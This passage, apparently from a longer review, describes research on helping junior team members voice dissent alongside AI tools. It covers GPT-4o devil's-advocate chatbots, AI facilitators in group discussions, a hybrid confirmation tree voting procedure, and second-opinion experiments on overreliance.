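Each group had three "seniors" and one randomly chosen "junior". In a 20-minute text chat, the group picked a new team leader or a contractor from three options. The seniors' briefing steered them towards a safe option by stressing stability, while the junior's steered her towards a risky one by stressing visible results. The junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect her pay, although everyone received the same amount.

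Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a GPT-4o chatbot posted a gentle counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the chatbot did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors couldn't tell that some of the chatbot's objections came from a colleague.

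The table shows juniors' average ratings out of 7, and how much they typed.

| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI-written counterarguments | Counterarguments plus rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The first column covers all 24 juniors and the others cover 12 each, so the columns aren't directly comparable. In a statistical model that allows for this, counterarguments left psychological safety unchanged but made juniors more satisfied and less marginalised. Rewording, which was meant to make juniors feel safer, lowered their psychological safety by 1.40 points and made them less satisfied.

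An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), covers 48 people in 12 groups who had only the counterarguments. It also found higher satisfaction and no significant change in psychological safety. It is not an independent replication, because the 48 people are probably half of the 96 in the later paper. Both papers report the same average and spread for the juniors' safety scores with the chatbot, and some of the quotations nearly match.

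Seniors gave the chatbot's messages little weight because they came from a chatbot. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Some also noticed that its position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it seem contrary for the sake of it. This was a fair reading, since the program objected every eight messages whatever the group thought. Hiding the junior's real objections among routine ones protected her identity but also gave the seniors good reason to ignore what she said.

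When seniors ignored a counterargument that the chatbot had written by itself, the junior lost nothing, and she could still feel that she wasn't the only one with a different opinion. But if the chatbot had reworded her own argument, she knew that the argument they ignored was hers. She also had less control over how and when it was presented. One junior said, "It conveyed my idea too formally." Others had to wait for the chatbot's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. One asked who would be responsible if the chatbot's words changed the decision. A junior whose point persuaded the seniors would also get no credit for it.

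The decision rule from the theory section, h × g × V > c, shows the trade-off. In the earlier example, speaking openly had an expected benefit of 5.2 units and a cost of 3. Suppose an anonymous channel cuts the cost to 1, but the chance that colleagues take the point seriously falls from one half to one tenth. The expected benefit is then 1.04 units, slightly more than the cost, so the doubter still uses the channel. A count of messages would look encouraging, even though her doubt is worth only a fifth as much to the team.

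Juniors typed more with rewording, which may mean that they dissented slightly more. But the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the extra text may have been the private messages themselves. Juniors sent no more messages than before, and groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

The options had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. Juniors were also disagreeing with colleagues about a preference, not with an AI about a fact. This difference could help the analyst. If a chatbot posted "Does the annual report give the same debt figure?", her colleagues could look up the answer instead of judging the question by who asked it. But they might find it odd for one chatbot to question another's summary and ignore both.

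Lee and colleagues suggest letting the sender preview and edit the reworded message and choose when it is sent, and having the group respond to each counterargument before voting. Requiring a response would address the problem of others ignoring a doubt. They haven't tested either idea.

### AI facilitators

A facilitator runs a discussion without arguing for any option. An AI in this role could ask for the views of people who are quiet because nobody else has asked them, and it wouldn't have to pretend to disagree with anyone.

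*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In this hidden profile task, the 30 facts together favoured one city, Eldoron, but each person's share of them favoured another, Myloria.

The researchers randomly assigned groups to get no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Neither kind of facilitator knew any of the facts. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

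| Help | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. The AI's main advantage seems to have been calling on people by name, which it did in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants found that this got quiet people talking, while one felt "singled out".

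None of this significantly improved decisions. The 8-point gap between groups with the AI and groups without help could easily be chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 23 points to a gain of about 7. In 63% of the groups with the AI, the facts members typed into the chat favoured Eldoron, yet only 23% of groups chose it. Groups gave more weight to facts about Myloria, which everyone had liked at the start. The paper quotes the researcher Alan Dennis, who summarised older findings of this kind by saying that giving a group information does not make it think.

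Facilitation helps people speak up, but it doesn't stop their colleagues from ignoring them. A facilitator might prompt the analyst to mention the $400 million, and her colleagues might read it and still use $40 million. The fully informed chatbot in the pilot-hiring task did improve decisions, but it told teams the answer, and an employer can't count on having a chatbot that knows it.

Facilitation also had little effect on members' ratings of their influence, their workload and the productivity of the discussion, which were similar in all four kinds of group. Members rated the AI facilitator as better than the human one at drawing out information but also as more distracting. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators' messages.

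In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a larger gap between how people felt and what changed. They had 879 people, in groups of three, discuss how to divide real donations among charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions, each about three charities, and members then made their own allocations. One study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The other, with 675, compared having no facilitator with having an AI that summarised the discussion or one that looked for specific problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions about them.

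Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion. Participation didn't become more equal either, and people sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator (14 per discussion instead of 15). Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, and one wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard".

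The facilitators did change where some of the money went. People with the facilitator that asked questions gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than people without a facilitator, and those with the one that summarised gave it 3.8 points less. The transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which made those proposals look more reasonable. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the explanation needs testing. If it is right, a facilitator could also keep a group considering one member's doubt, whether or not it is correct, by repeating that the member remembers a different figure.

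The charity studies are a poor test of dissent because groups that agreed more had more say over the donations, so anyone who held out reduced their group's influence. A rise in agreement would also have been ambiguous, since people could have persuaded one another or a doubter could have given in. In both facilitation trials, people had no AI answer to reject, so neither trial can show whether a facilitator makes teams too suspicious of correct AI answers.

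### Independent answers and a tiebreak

The remedies so far rely on someone deciding to speak up. A team can avoid this by collecting everyone's answers before anyone knows who disagrees with whom. A member with doubts then doesn't have to raise an objection, because her answer is already on record.

*Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure of this kind, called the hybrid confirmation tree, for questions with two possible answers:

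1. One person answers without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI answers the same question independently.
3. If the two answers match, the team accepts them.
4. If they differ, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides.

This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI. In the theory section's example, where each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure gives the right answer 82.6% of the time and needs the second person in 38% of cases. Pooling all five members' judgements with the AI's raises accuracy to 88.1% but requires all five people to judge every case.

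The researchers tried the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice and decided alone. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and was 4.45 points overall.

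It gained this accuracy by following the AI more often. The next table shows how often the final answer was right when the person's own answer differed from the AI's, which happened in about a third of cases.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | Same person decides after seeing the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

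People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether or not it was right. Tiebreakers had no answer to defend, and since the AI was right 77% of the time, they usually agreed with it. But they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Across all cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the tree is more accurate overall as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

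So the procedure reduces under-reliance but increases overreliance, letting more of the AI's errors through than ordinary advice does. It also records every first disagreement. The procedure is worthwhile for a team that wants as many right answers as possible. A hospital that considers a missed tumour much worse than a false alarm would have to look at the two kinds of error separately.

Part of the gain comes from extra labour, since the tree used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with AI advice had no colleague to consult. A fairer test would let them consult one on the same share of cases. The gain also depends on the tiebreaker's accuracy. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the tree beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tiebreaker was among the most accurate third of people, and did 1 to 3.3 points worse when the tiebreaker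 was among the least accurate.

No live team took part, and the second person in the data didn't know that she was breaking a tie. In an office she would know, and if the other person were her manager, she might guess which answer was the manager's and choose accordingly. The first person might also secretly copy the AI to avoid a review. A team would have to hide who gave which answer, which is hard when only three people work on the case.

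Under this procedure, the analyst would write down the debt from the annual report before anyone on her team opens the chatbot's page. Because the two figures don't match, a colleague would then check the report, and she wouldn't have to interrupt the meeting. But the team wanted a summary to avoid reading the report, and now at least one person must read it anyway, so the team might use the procedure only for the few figures that determine the valuation. The colleague also has to check the report itself, because if he relies on a plausible guess, he may outvote the one person who knows the correct figure.

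Having people write down a private answer before seeing the AI's is easier, but there is less evidence for it. Every group in the devil's advocate experiment did this, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Seven student teams are too few to settle whether talking before or after seeing the AI's answer works better. Results from Asch's task suggest that answering in writing helps people resist a wrong majority. But forming a view first may also lead people to reject good advice. In the table above, people who had done so took the AI's correct advice only about a third of the time. A team that records first answers may need a rule for what happens next, because members may just defend their answers.

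### Second opinions

A person who sees an AI's answer may question it more if she also sees a colleague's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, with three experiments in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's advice. The workers did the task alone, so the experiments show how a dissenting opinion affects the people who receive it, but not whether anyone would have voiced it.

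In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some workers saw a second opinion on every review. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't clearly change. Both effects were stronger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. The results differed little whether the researchers said the opinion came from another person or another AI. In the first experiment, these workers also took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions.

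The likely reason is that the second opinions often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. The five-member team would have the same problem, since the AI is right in 63% of the cases where one member disagrees with it. Someone who abandons the AI's answer at every disagreement will therefore lose more right answers than she gains. Among these trials, this is the clearest case of a remedy that reduced overreliance by making people reject correct output.

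In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. As a group, they again relied less on both right and wrong advice. But those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, as long as the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to ask. Lu and colleagues compared those who asked with similar people who had no such option, but people who know when they need help may be better at the task in ways that are hard to match.

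Asking also carried no social risk for these workers, because no colleague learned that they had doubts. In a meeting, if you ask someone to check the chatbot's debt figure, everyone learns that you don't trust it. The analyst could message a colleague privately instead. If he has read the report too, she will learn whether her memory is right before she has to contradict anyone, but the rest of the team will hear about it only if she or the colleague speaks up.
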